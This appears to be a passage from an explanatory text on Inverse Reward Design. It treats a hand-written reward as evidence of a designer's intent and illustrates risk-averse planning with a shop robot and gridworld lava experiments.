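The assumption doesn't help when all demonstrators share the same correlation. If ten people steer the robot through the same aisles, weights of 0.9 and −0.1 match each person's average features nearly as well as 0.3 and 0.5 do. The assumption can also discard a real preference. If half the staff like speed and half dislike it, a reward that fits everyone will tend to leave speed out, which is wrong for all of them.

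### A written reward as evidence

The engineer can also avoid choosing a single set of weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer wrote by hand, but its reasoning also applies to a fitted one. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them, so the weights are good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

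Call the written weights w̃, and let f̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows them in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights w is more likely to write w̃ if the resulting behaviour earns a high true reward, with probability proportional to exp(β w·f̃). The number β says how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives

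P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·f̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·f̃) over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of them. One approximation uses a random sample of possible rewards. Another replaces Z(w) with the maximum-entropy sum over trajectories, Σ exp(w·f(τ)), raised to the power β. The formula then becomes the posterior from β demonstrations with average features f̃.

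All the earlier results about flat directions apply here too. If an engineer wrote weights of 0.9 and −0.1 for the usual aisles and β were 50, the robot would be as unsure about the difference between the weights as it was after 50 demonstrations. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava feature is zero in every trajectory, so the likelihood does not depend on the lava weight and the posterior for that weight equals the prior.

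### Planning for the worst plausible weights

The robot has to use this uncertainty deliberately. If it maximised the average reward over the posterior, it would act exactly as if the average weights were correct, because the reward is linear in the weights. In the shop it would drive past the customers as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

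choose τ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·f(τ)

On the crowded Saturday, the 95% interval for the speed weight minus the clearance weight runs from −0.75 to 2.75. If the sampled weights span that interval, the fast run close to people has a worst-case reward of −0.75 and the slow run far from people −2.75. A medium aisle with average speed and clearance, if there is one, scores 0 under all the weights, so the robot takes it. Its true reward is also 0, between −0.2 for the fast run and 0.2 for the slow one. Without a medium aisle, the robot would still choose the fast run, because the rule protects against uncertainty but does not correct a posterior that favors the wrong run.

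The worst case also depends on the reference point, meaning the features that are assigned zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features of one option are set to zero, the robot picks another option only if every sampled set of weights gives it a higher reward. They tried three reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best, perhaps because their test environments were so similar to it. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each time step. A single sample then needs to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain, instead of to all of them together.

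The experiments used a grid world where the robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot's features included one for lava, which the designer had never needed. A robot that treated the written reward as literal often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot avoided it.

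Another version resembles the shop problem. In training, two terrain sensors always agreed, so their features were collinear. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, depending on which sensor the written weights happened to emphasise. The cautious robot allowed for either sensor being the one that mattered, and preferred targets on which both agreed.

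In harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. When the written reward was a linear function of these measurements, the cautious robot still avoided the lava. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and uncertainty about the weights does not protect against a wrong label.

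Planning for the worst case can make a robot reject a better option even when that option is safe. Suppose a new aisle offers a speed of 2 and a clearance of 0.8, and the usual roomy aisle offers 1 and 1. The true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so the new aisle is better. If the sampled weights include −0.115 for speed and 0.635 for clearance, the new aisle's worst case is 0.28 and the usual aisle's is 0.52, so the robot never tries the new one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids "a giant pot of gold" because it has never come across one.

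The method also needs a prior that gives some probability to the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain only as colour values, there might be no linear reward that penalised lava correctly, and the posterior would contain only wrong rewards. The simple model of the designer also does not cover someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. On Saturday, the shop robot could stop in front of the crowd and ask whether to go through or around, the same choice a probe scene offers.
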